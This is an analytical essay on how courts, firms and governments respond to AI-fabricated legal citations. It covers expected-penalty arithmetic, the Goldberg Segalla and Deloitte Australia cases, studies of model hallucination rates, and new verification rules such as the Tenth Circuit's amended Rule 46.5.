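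Courts also penalise lawyers more heavily for responding badly when an error comes to light. In *After the Hallucination* (2026), the legal analyst Adam Feldman (not the lawyer in Flycatcher) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much more common when the lawyer misled the court, blamed somebody else or repeated the mistake, and much less common after a prompt admission. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in Fletcher v. Experian and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Rewarding honesty makes sense because it saves everybody time, but it also means that a lawyer who never checks AI-generated work and plans to apologise at once if caught risks less than the headline penalties suggest.

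### When skipping the check pays

In purely financial terms, it pays a lawyer to skip the check when

(chance of an error) × (chance of detection) × (penalty) < cost of checking.

"Detection" has to mean both that someone notices the error and that a court punishes it, because many noticed errors go unpunished.

The earlier brief with 40 citations costs $1,000 to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT models fabricate legal citations. The best model they tested did so 1.23% of the time, and the newest 6.57%. If the errors are independent, a 40-citation brief has a 39% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lower rate and a 93% chance at the higher one. If somebody notices half of the faulty briefs, and courts impose a monetary penalty in 27% of those cases, as they have for lawyers in the database, a faulty brief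 has a 13.5% chance of leading to a monetary penalty.

The median penalty is $3,000, but a few large awards raise the average. Legal Reader gives a total of more than $1.15 million in monetary sanctions, an average of about $7,000 across the roughly 160 US cases with such a sanction. The table shows the expected penalty for a lawyer who files without checking.

| Chance of an error, as the lawyer sees it | Penalty of $3,000 | Penalty of $7,000 | Penalty of $110,204 |
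|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | $380 | $880 | $13,800 |
| 39% | $160 | $370 | $5,800 |
| 1% | $4 | $9 | $150 |

At the usual penalties, a lawyer saves money by skipping a $1,000 full check, even when nearly certain that the brief contains a fabrication. A quick search to confirm that the cases exist costs $200 at a minute per citation, which is less than the expected penalty in each of the top two rows of the $7,000 column. Current fines may therefore persuade a well-informed lawyer to look the cases up, but probably not to read them, and reading is the only way to find a misrepresented source.

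The calculation leaves out the risk to the lawyer's licence, which is worth far more than most fines. Six months of full-time work at $300 an hour comes to about $288,000. If one in a hundred lawyers whose errors came to light were suspended for six months, the expected loss in the top row would rise by about $1,340, which is more than the check costs. For lawyers who know the odds, the remote threat of suspension may be a stronger deterrent than the fines.

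Many lawyers, however, do not know how likely an error is, and the bottom row of the table applies to them. A lawyer who puts the chance at 1% has no financial reason to check, even if every penalty is as large as the one in Couvrette. The penalty would have to be about $740,000 to give that lawyer a reason.

This kind of confidence can persist despite direct evidence against it. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The course may be more useful than the fine because it addresses what the lawyer believed about the risk.

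Self-represented litigants account for about 59% of the US entries, and many of them cannot pay much. If a litigant has only $500, the expected penalty in the top row falls to about $60. Checking is also harder for them than for a lawyer because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they lack subscriptions to the commercial databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analysed the database, regards these litigants largely as victims of the tools, since most Americans cannot afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

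Judges mostly just warn self-represented litigants, though an Ohio appeals court fined one $100 for citing fabricated cases. Some judges have restricted litigants' future filings instead of imposing penalties. In May 2026, a Florida appeals court barred one litigant from filing anything without a lawyer, and a federal court in Missouri ordered another to attach a certification to every future filing.

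### Who finds the errors

Opposing lawyers found the fabrications in Mata, Flycatcher and Doiban, but they often miss fabrications, and judges have started to complain. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to Noland v. Land of the Free, which a California appeals court decided in September 2025. The losing side's lawyer had written drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, run them through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed them without reading them again. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000. It also found the appeal frivolous, which would normally be a reason to award the other side its legal fees, but it refused because that side's lawyers had apparently not noticed the fake quotations until the court raised them.

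Two months later, in Nuvola v. Wright, a Minnesota trial court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the citations in his opponent's brief, which included non-existent cases. The judge thought that answering an argument includes a basic check of its citations, and that the court should not be the last line of defence. The lawyer escaped punishment because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

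In a California dispute over custody of a dog, a lawyer's failure to check citations hurt the client. Joan Pablo Torres Campos's lawyer answered a letter without noticing that two of the cases it cited were fake, then copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge signed. Torres Campos appealed on the ground that the order relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to object because his lawyer had put the cases in the order. In the Mississippi case from June 2026, both sides had cited fake authorities.

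Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. That seems right for fines, since these lawyers certified nothing false. Refusing to reimburse them is easier to defend, and it strengthens the incentive that fee awards like MacMull's create.

Relying on opponents to catch errors adds to the total bill. If the opponent's lawyer also has to check all 40 citations, that costs another $1,000, which the opponent's client normally pays, whether or not the first lawyer checked them. The approach also fails when neither side has a lawyer. Droit-inc quotes Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, who said in August 2026 that papers from self-represented litigants had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which the courts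 now have to verify one by one.

### Rodriguez's case for amending Rule 11

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that Rule 11 has failed to deter lawyers from citing fake cases and that the rule needs amending. Many more cases followed Mata, which was supposed to be a warning. In the federal Rule 11 cases that Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, while some judges imposed nothing. Meanwhile, AI saves lawyers time and money, and 54% of lawyers at private US firms said in a 2025 survey that they used it at work.

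In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not worked as deterrents, and removed three lawyers from the case instead. The Sixth Circuit said much the same in March 2026, when it fined two lawyers $15,000 each. The lead lawyer in Coomer v. Lindell, a Colorado case, paid a $3,000 sanction jointly with his firm in 2025. He was fined another $5,000 in 2026 for mis-citing a case, although he might have made that mistake without AI.

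Rodriguez proposes that judges who start proceedings themselves should apply the ordinary test of reasonable conduct in every circuit, which would end the Second Circuit's requirement of bad faith. Judges could order the offender to pay the other side's fees without a formal motion. The 21-day safe harbor would no longer cover hallucinated authorities, so opponents would have a reason to report them at once. Rodriguez also wants the rule to spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves.

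In 2024, two scholars disagreed about how much Rule 11 could do. Jessica Gunder argued that it was inadequate for generative AI because it does not apply to disputes over the exchange of evidence, has awkward procedures and offers the safe harbor. She expected judges to punish only lawyers who knew their statements were false or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts. She was right about cases like Cohen, but many courts have since punished lawyers who simply failed to check, sometimes using powers outside Rule 11. Raymond Brescia expected sanctions to deter some misconduct but thought that preventing the worst harm might take rules that apply in advance, such as orders to disclose the use of AI. Disclosure may not stay useful for long. The legal journalist Joe Patrice told KIOS that AI is entering nearly all the software lawyers use, so every document will soon carry the same label.

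Rodriguez's evidence shows that sanctions have not been enough, but not that they have had no effect. The number of AI-drafted filings may have grown so fast that more of them contained fabrications, even though fear of sanctions made fabrication less likely in each one. Rodriguez also collected the cases before the fall in 2026.

The amendments would probably help a little. The reasonableness test would make a penalty more likely, fee awards would make it larger, and removing the safe harbor would bring more errors to a judge's attention. But removing it would also take away a strong reason for lawyers to withdraw a paper quickly when an opponent challenges it. None of these three changes would influence a lawyer who thinks the chance of an error is 1%, although clearer guidance on what to check might.

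### Why the number of rulings fell

Penalties, greater awareness and better models could each have reduced the number of fabricated citations in 2026.

Lawyers' share of the US decisions barely changed, from 40% in 2025 to 38% in 2026 up to late July. By October Vaquill had counted 361 lawyer decisions for 2026, about 39% of the roughly 920 US decisions for that year. If penalties were the main cause of the fall, lawyers should have improved more than self-represented litigants, who have less to lose, and their share should have dropped noticeably. Penalties could still have had an effect if lawyers took up AI faster than the public did, because the growing number of users would have hidden an improvement in their habits. But the figures show no evidence of such an improvement, and the heaviest penalties came too late to explain a fall that began in the spring.

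Awareness of fake cases fits the steady shares better, because news about them reaches people with and without a lawyer, but this explanation is very hard to test. Awareness also wasn't enough for the Louisiana lawyer, who trusted his next draft even though he knew the previous one had contained fabrications.

The evidence on whether better models fabricate fewer citations is mixed. Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025. Each model had been the default in the free version, which many litigants use. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

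The early models fabricated about 25% of their citations. That rate fell to 1.23% for the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also put more citations into each document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check. People probably used 2025 models to write many of the filings behind the spring 2026 rulings, so this test does little to support the idea that better models caused the fall at that point.

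An analysis that Nature reported in November 2026 is much more encouraging. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the researchers chose 50 well-known quirks of language models from publications of 2022 to 2025, then tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on the prompts that had once revealed them. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described. The newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

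Unlike the Princeton test, the Nature analysis includes models released up to a year after GPT-5.1, and it concerns academic papers rather than court decisions. It also reuses published prompts, and developers may have fixed their models' errors on those prompts specifically, whereas the Princeton team requested the kinds of document that had already got people into trouble in court. The newer models are probably the main reason for the difference in results. Running Princeton's 92 requests on the models of late 2026 would largely settle whether they are.

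Better models also take time to change what people submit. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, commenting on the Nature analysis, said fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably in part because people still use older models. Topaz led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, described in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The audit found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days to appear, so most of the papers from those seven weeks were written in 2025, before the newest models in the Nature analysis existed.

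A model that no longer invents sources can still misrepresent real ones. Demir gave ten models excerpts from US court opinions and asked them to pick, from a list of options, what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had removed the right answer, so the correct response was "none of these". The six conventional language models, most of them cheaper versions from 2026, chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. Misrepresented sources already appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database. If newer models invent fewer sources but keep misrepresenting real ones, the number of rulings will fall faster than the number of bad briefs, because opponents are less likely to notice misrepresentations.

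## When the firm answers: a Chicago law firm and Deloitte

In 2025, an American law firm with about 440 lawyers and the Australian branch of the consultancy Deloitte both delivered work that cited invented sources, after their own staff had reviewed it. Steven Feldman practised alone, so nobody else in his office could have caught his false citations. A large firm should be better at checking, because colleagues can review each draft, and easier to deter, because it has enough money to pay a serious penalty.

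### Four partners and one invented case

In January 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $24 million over lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority flat where two children had suffered permanent brain damage. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, filed a motion on 17 March challenging the verdict. One of the cases it cited, Mack v. Anderson, did not exist. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), Judge Thomas Cushing described how one partner had put the case into the draft and three others had let it through.

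Danielle Malaty, a partner with eleven years' experience, used ChatGPT to research and draft parts of the motion. She knew it could hallucinate, but told Cushing she had not realised it could make up a case name and reference. She did not look the cases up, and expected the partners who saw the draft after her to review it. Her drafts went to Daniel Woods. William O'Connell, who co-led the firm's appeals group, ran the drafting team. Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, signed the motion. He had looked through it for typing errors and mistakes about the trial but relied on O'Connell for the law, and said nobody expected him to "cite check over 58 cases". The firm later explained that colleagues sent finished filings to Mason's assistant, who filed them on a template that already contained his electronic signature.

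Mason had more reason to read Mack than any other case in the motion. Cushing had barred the authority from suggesting, without expert evidence, that the lead came from somewhere else, and Mason had repeatedly lost that argument in front of the jury. Mack appeared to be a state Supreme Court decision in his favour that nobody had mentioned during the trial. The citation was also visibly wrong, because the text attributed the decision to the Supreme Court but the reference was to the intermediate appeals court's reports. Cushing considered Mason's point that he could hardly read every case his partners cited, but held that a reasonable inquiry had to include reading at least this one.

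Extra reviewers can make a document less safe if each relies on the others. Suppose a reviewer who knows that nobody else will check catches 80% of fabricated cases. Three people working that hard would together miss fewer than one in 100. But if each assumes that somebody else has looked the cases up, and catches only 10%, together they catch 27%, far fewer than the one careful reviewer.

Colleagues can also miss a fabrication because the argument around it is correct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *ChatGPT Editing Adding Hallucinations to Otherwise Accurate Material?* (2026) reproduces a Connecticut Supreme Court order about a lawyer who researched his briefs on Lexis and verified the citations before pasting the drafts into ChatGPT to improve the writing. ChatGPT added some citations and altered others. His colleagues reviewed the result and saw nothing wrong, because the statements of law were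 still accurate. Lawyers from a legal clinic, who represented outside groups in the case, noticed the false citations.

From July 2023, Goldberg Segalla required its lawyers to get approval before using AI. On 12 March 2025, five days before it filed the motion, the firm replaced that rule with a duty to review AI output meticulously. Malaty had already used ChatGPT on two other motions, which the firm filed with false citations in January and February, so the change does not explain the failure. Both rules relied on the drafting lawyer to obey them, and a reviewer could not tell from the draft whether she had. Mason said he had no reason to suspect AI use because the firm banned it, but by the day he signed, the policy allowed it on certain conditions without prior approval.

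### The 58 days after the challenge

The plaintiffs' lawyer reported on 20 May that Mack did not seem to exist. In June the firm apologised in a footnote, described an "exhaustive investigation" that pointed to one lawyer's use of AI, and fired Malaty. At a hearing on 17 July, 58 days after the challenge, Mason told Cushing three times that the problem was a single case.

The plaintiffs' lawyer then identified 14 places where the motion misstated a case it cited. In one, the firm wrote that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a cut in a jury's award, when the court had refused to cut a $12 million verdict. The two earlier motions contained about a dozen more false citations and quotations, including a second non-existent case. Goldberg Segalla blamed AI only for the two invented cases and did not explain the rest.

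Cushing considered this worse than the original mistake. Once the firm knew about ChatGPT, reading the cited cases would have exposed the other errors. Looking up 58 cases at five minutes each would have taken less than five hours, but the plaintiffs' lawyer ended up spending 59.5 hours on the problem. In December 2025 Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000 to that lawyer's firm, a total equal to 59.5 hours at $1,000 an hour.

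Malaty, Woods and O'Connell paid nothing. None of the three had signed, and Illinois's Rule 137, the state's counterpart to Rule 11, allows sanctions on the person who signed and on the client. Cushing added that Malaty had already lost her job and attracted a lot of bad publicity. The day before the July hearing, another Chicago judge had imposed a $10 sanction on Malaty for about a dozen invalid citations in a different case. She did not mention that sanction when Cushing asked about her honesty.

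Illinois appeals courts disagree about whether a judge can punish the signer's firm under the rule. Cushing did not have to settle the question, because Goldberg Segalla accepted responsibility and asked him to impose any fine on the firm alone. He still made Mason pay a share, which keeps some of the risk on the person who signs, although the order does not prevent the firm from reimbursing Mason.

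The housing authority suffered too, because Cushing struck out two sections of its motion, including the whole argument that the damages were excessive. This was milder than the outcome in Flycatcher, where Affable lost its entire defence, but on a $24 million verdict, losing that argument could easily cost the authority more than the fine.

The plaintiffs' own work may also have contained an error. *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, a post by another law firm, HeplerBroom, reports that their sanctions motion quoted a line about candour that came from ChatGPT and does not appear in the opinion they cited.

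### Supervision and the firm's share of the blame

American lawyers have a separate duty to supervise, under ethics rules that most states base on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules, and anyone who directly supervises another lawyer must make similar efforts for that person. Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers. In *The AI Accountability Reckoning*, Gan reads the two rules as requiring AI policies, staff training and supervision of outside AI suppliers. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the association says that lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, and that they must review AI output, including citations, and correct the errors before submitting it to a court.

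Rule 5.1 also makes partners responsible for a colleague's breach if they learn of it in time to limit the harm and fail to act. Cushing relied on this part of the rule, which fits the 58 days after the challenge very well but does not cover a partner who never found out because he never looked. The duty to have measures in place covers that partner, though the phrase "reasonable efforts" leaves it very open to argument what those measures should be.

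In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from Johnson v. Dunn, an Alabama case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow. Gan attributes this to the firm's AI committee, clear policies and verification procedures, which the three lawyers had ignored.

Goldberg Segalla also had a policy that its lawyer had ignored, and it paid $49,500. The two results may be consistent, because Goldberg Segalla accepted responsibility and had understated its errors to the judge. But sparing a firm for its policies has a drawback, because a policy is easy to write and show to a judge, and Butler Snow's did not stop three of its lawyers. Making a firm pay whenever its lawyers file fabrications gives it a reason to find out what prevents them, but if it expects to pay whatever it does, it has less reason to investigate itself honestly.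 Courts could deal with both problems by reducing the penalty only for firms that can prove their procedures are followed, for example with a log of who opened each case and when.

English courts have paid more attention to how firms are run. In Ayinde (2025), the High Court held that lawyers remain responsible for fictitious authorities whether or not an AI tool produced them. It also said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had to take practical measures, and that judges would ask in future cases whether they had. Definely's *Why review needs to be structurally independent of drafting* describes Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University, a November 2025 case that went further. The court made a wasted costs order, which compensates the other side for expense caused by a lawyer's poor conduct, against the firm rather than the named solicitor. Definely, which has an interest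 in the point because it sells contract-review software, says the court treated the fabrications as a failure of management and verification controls. It adds that the English solicitors' regulator now expects supervision to cover the use of AI.

Other American courts have divided the penalty between the lawyer and the firm. The Connecticut court ordered the lawyer and his firm to donate $1,000 each to a legal education body. *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (Mealey's, 2026) reports an appeal in which the lawyer had to pay $8,000 and the firm $2,500.

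| Case | Consequences for individual lawyers | Consequences for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan (Illinois, 2025) | $10,000 for the signer, nothing for the drafter | $49,500 |
| Johnson v. Dunn (Alabama, 2025) | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar for three lawyers | None |
| Ndaryiyumvire (England, 2025) | No costs order | Wasted costs order |
| Connecticut appeals (2026) | $1,000 and six extra hours of training | $1,000 |
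| New York appeal (2026) | $8,000 | $2,500 |

A firm should probably bear a substantial share of the responsibility. Individual lawyers can read the cases they cite, but only the firm's management can decide who checks a joint draft, how much time they get, and whether an assistant may file it using a template with the signature already on it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

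The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report is dated 4 July 2025. Emails the department released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025) show that an official had gone through the footnotes three days earlier. The official listed nine broken links and three problems with page numbers but did not ask whether the sources existed.

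Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, first spotted the errors, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025). He found more than a dozen fabrications that the report attributed to his colleagues. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about them. The report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books that she confirmed do not exist, and cited one of them in six footnotes, each with page numbers. It also cited a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams, misspelled a federal judge's name, and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

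Deloitte gave its explanation in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The client had agreed to let Deloitte use AI for a different task, analysing computer code.

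This explanation resembles the one in the Connecticut case, where AI also damaged references during final editing, but Deloitte's list of corrections makes it harder to accept in full. The firm replaced all six footnotes to the invented Crawford book with one chapter from a real book, without page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article, on personal responsibility in social security, with a real article of hers on the organisation of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and added a paper on regulation by two other authors. A formatting tool can garble a title, but it is hard to see how one could turn either Adams article into the other, so some of the footnotes probably never recorded where the claims had come from.

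Like Mason, Deloitte began by understating the problem. On 22 August it assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text. Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause. Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw replied that nobody had told her department AI was to blame, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The September letter said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with the firm's policies. In October Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, apologised in a letter, Deloitte (2025), that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

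Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. She argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte had repaid the money. The contract was worth about A$440,000, so the firm kept roughly 78% of its fee. Deloitte corrected the report in September and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

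### Holding a consultant to account

Deloitte faced no opponent with a reason to attack its footnotes and no judge who could order an explanation. It also held no policy-advice licence for a regulator to suspend. Its client could rely on the contract and could hire another firm next time.

A refund is a fairly weak incentive to check footnotes. The report had at least 141 of them, and checking each for five minutes would take just under 12 hours and cost about A$5,900 at an assumed A$500 an hour. If the final instalment is all the firm can lose, checking saves money only if the chance of losing it is above 6%. The chance may well be higher than that for a public report on a controversial welfare system, which specialists will read. It is probably much lower for a confidential report to a private company, since someone like Rudge would never see it.

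Future work matters more. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings, lists at least four Deloitte contracts active in the second half of 2025, together worth about A$26.8 million. Suppliers that breach the government's code of conduct can lose a contract or miss out on the next one. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), officials told senators in December that the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

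In August 2024, Finance suspended the market research company McNair yellowSquares from the panel of advisers through which the department had hired Deloitte. An independent report blamed an employee who had broken company policy, much as Goldberg Segalla blamed Malaty. McNair regained its place after a year, by which time the managing director had resigned and the company had introduced better data validation, GPS tracking on its devices and spot checks by supervisors. The suspension therefore led the company to build oversight into its work, which a refund does not require. Suspending a supplier as large as Deloitte would be harder, because many departments depend on its work.

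The government has also changed its contract terms. Oberon Review reports that firms on the main advisory panels must now declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, and that new clauses will hold contractors fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set deadlines of the end of 2025 for the panels and early 2026 for the standard contracts. The law firm Mallesons explains that the government's model clauses also cover record-keeping and ban suppliers from using AI systems that the buyer has prohibited.

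These terms should make it easier to demand a refund, but they probably would not have prevented the errors. Deloitte was already responsible for its report, and its own policy required it to tell the client about AI. A firm that declares its planned use of AI when it quotes for a job may not foresee that someone will paste the footnotes into a chatbot seven months later.

The public also knows less about who answered for the mistake at Deloitte. Cushing's order names all four partners and explains what each did. In the published Deloitte letters, the names of the partners who ran the project are blacked out. In the apology, Gorton promised only "appropriate actions" under internal policies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any individual has answered for the report, as the firm has.

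### Rewarding people who check

Fahn and Li, economists at the University of Hong Kong who discuss the Deloitte report, blame such failures on what firms reward. AI makes a polished document easy to produce, yet firms still judge employees by their documents. Checking remains slow and largely invisible, so rational employees do too little of it. Fahn and Li doubt that AI can take over the checking, except in fields like mathematics, where software can verify a proof. They add that people check less carefully when they believe a system has already checked the work, a form of automation bias.

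They propose two remedies. A firm can start verification earlier, as programmers do when they write tests before generating the code that must pass them. Or it can stop rewarding volume and speed, and promote people who catch subtle errors or challenge plausible but wrong conclusions. They warn that firms that do neither will drift towards standardised work that is easy to check and leaves little room for judgment.

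The theory fits Deloitte fairly well. The firm's last payment depended on delivering the final report, and the client checked only links and page numbers. Spending twelve hours opening sources would have cost the firm money without changing anything the client was likely to notice.

This explanation fits Goldberg Segalla less well. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge as much for reading a case as for writing about it, although clients may refuse to pay four partners to read the same 58 cases. Cushing's order also contains no information about how the firm paid or promoted its partners. A simpler explanation is that nobody was assigned to check the cases. Malaty left the checking to later reviewers, Mason left it to O'Connell's team, and no step in the process required anyone to confirm that it was done.

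Redesigning the process would therefore have helped most before the errors left the firms. Goldberg Segalla could have assigned one named person to open every case, and kept Mason's electronic signature off the motion until that person had finished. Deloitte could have formatted its footnotes with ordinary reference-management software instead of a language model, since such software works from a stored list and doesn't invent titles. If staff do use AI for the final polish, someone has to check the citations afterward.

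Rewards matter more once somebody has found the first error, because the easiest course then is to believe it is the only one. A partner who rereads the firm's motion and discovers 14 misrepresented cases creates an expensive problem for colleagues. Promoting people for such discoveries would help, but it is difficult to do fairly, because a reviewer who reports no errors may have read every source or none of them. Firms could tell the difference by planting a few false citations in internal drafts and recording the share that each reviewer finds. Somebody would then have to remove every planted citation before the firm filed the document.

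## Requiring a person to verify: the Tenth Circuit's rule

Four partners at Goldberg Segalla worked on a motion that cited an invented case, and none of them had to confirm that somebody had looked it up. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming, will require that confirmation for every brief and motion starting 1 January 2027. It posted the rule on 20 November 2026. Keckley (2026) reported in *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* that no federal appeals court had previously adopted a rule on AI in filings.

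### What a signature will certify

The Tenth Circuit's existing Rule 46.5 works much like Rule 11. It binds lawyers and self-represented litigants alike, but it does not mention citations. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) sets out four things that, under the amended rule, a human must have independently verified:

- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
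- each authority supports the proposition it accompanies;
- the paper complies with all relevant rules and ethical obligations.

The third item goes furthest, because somebody has to read each case to check it.

The person who signs can still have someone else verify, as when a partner gives the job to an associate, but the signer then vouches that it was done. Under this rule, Larry Mason, who signed the Goldberg Segalla motion and relied on a colleague for the law, would have had to ask whether anyone had opened the 58 cases.

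The court widened the rule after public comment. The proposal of 18 September covered only documents prepared with generative AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*. The final version applies whether or not AI was used, although Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, described it as a rule for filings that use AI. The proposal also required a human to check the accuracy of the legal analysis. The final wording instead requires a check that each authority supports its proposition, which is easier to judge because opposing lawyers nearly always think each other's analysis is wrong. The proposal limited the certification to the signer's knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. That limit probably survives, because the new wording belongs to the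 same part of the rule.

Because the Tenth Circuit's rule covers every filing, the court will not have to decide what counts as AI before it can find a breach. That question can arise under rules that apply only to AI. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies to any AI that generates content in response to a prompt or query, which might include a grammar tool. In California, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* defines AI broadly enough to include tools connected to proprietary databases, so it may well cover Westlaw's AI features.

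The court can impose a sanction on the signer, the client or both.

| Possible consequence | Available before 2027 | Who mainly loses |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the affected issue as waived | No | The client |
| Striking the filing | No | The client |
| Dismissing the appeal or affirming the judgment | Yes | The client |
| Fine | Yes | Whoever the court names |
| Paying the opponent's expenses, including legal fees | Yes | Whoever the court names |
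| Disciplinary proceedings | Yes | The lawyer |

Waiver is milder than dismissal, because a party with four arguments and one fake case loses only the argument that relied on it. Waiver still punishes a client who probably knew nothing about the citation, as the default judgment did in Flycatcher. The court's disciplinary plan already forbids clients to reimburse a lawyer's fine, but the loss of a waived argument cannot be shifted from the client to the lawyer. The National Law Review called for the court to weigh the filer's conduct and be lenient when the filer promptly corrects an isolated mistake.

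Most of these powers are old, and the court had already used some of them against fake citations. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit ruled against a self-represented litigant and held that her misuse of AI was enough by itself to dismiss the appeal. Two months later, the court ordered Kusmin Linda Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself against Frontier Airlines, to pay the airline $1,000, as Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026) describes another early case, in which a lawyer received only a warning.

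### The Fifth Circuit relies on existing duties

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certificate three years earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* (2023) reproduces the draft, which would have required filers to check a box declaring either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. The court received thirteen comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers. In June 2024 it dropped the idea and posted a notice reminding lawyers of that duty.

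The court tested this approach in February 2026, when it fined a Texas lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 over a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements (*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod, 2026). Hersh was defending a colleague whom a trial judge had sanctioned for failing to investigate a client's claims, and most of the invented quotations concerned the limits on sanctioning lawyers. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases and that the problem was getting worse. The court could punish Hersh under those rules, but she had not checked the brief despite them.

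The court had to work quite hard to establish what had happened. Hersh first blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions" of the cases and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this answer credible and sent her more questions. She then named several legal databases as her sources, but the judges checked the case summaries on three free ones and found none of the false quotations. She also admitted using AI but claimed she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, which the judges did not believe.

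With the two-box certificate, the court could have skipped much of this, since the statements beside both boxes would have been false. The Tenth Circuit's version would have made the court's job simpler still, because 16 quotations that do not appear in their sources are very strong evidence that nobody checked them, whatever software the lawyer used.

### State courts and individual judges

Colorado's Supreme Court added language to the state's professional conduct rules to make clear that AI does not reduce a lawyer's responsibilities. Julia Martinez, who chaired the drafting subcommittee, told the justices that the changes created no new obligations, according to Colorado Politics' *‘Lawyers haven’t gotten the message’* (2025). Casey Frank, a Denver lawyer, called the changes "unobjectionable" because they contained nothing a court could enforce. Frank wanted lawyers to attest in each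 filing that they had verified any AI output.

Connecticut went further in June 2026. Its judges now require filers to verify AI-generated citations, legal authorities and evidence, and may impose sanctions that end the case (Steele, 2026, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). Texas is considering a duty for every filing. The proposal came as a state bar survey found that AI use among Texas lawyers had more than doubled since 2024 (LaRowe, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court Weighs New Rules To Tackle AI Misuse*).

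| Court | Status in early December 2026 | Filings covered | What somebody must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | Adopted, in force from January 2027 | All | Existence, accuracy, support for the argument, compliance with other rules |
| Texas state courts | Preliminary approval, no final order | All | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| Connecticut state courts | Issued June 2026 | Those using AI output | AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence |
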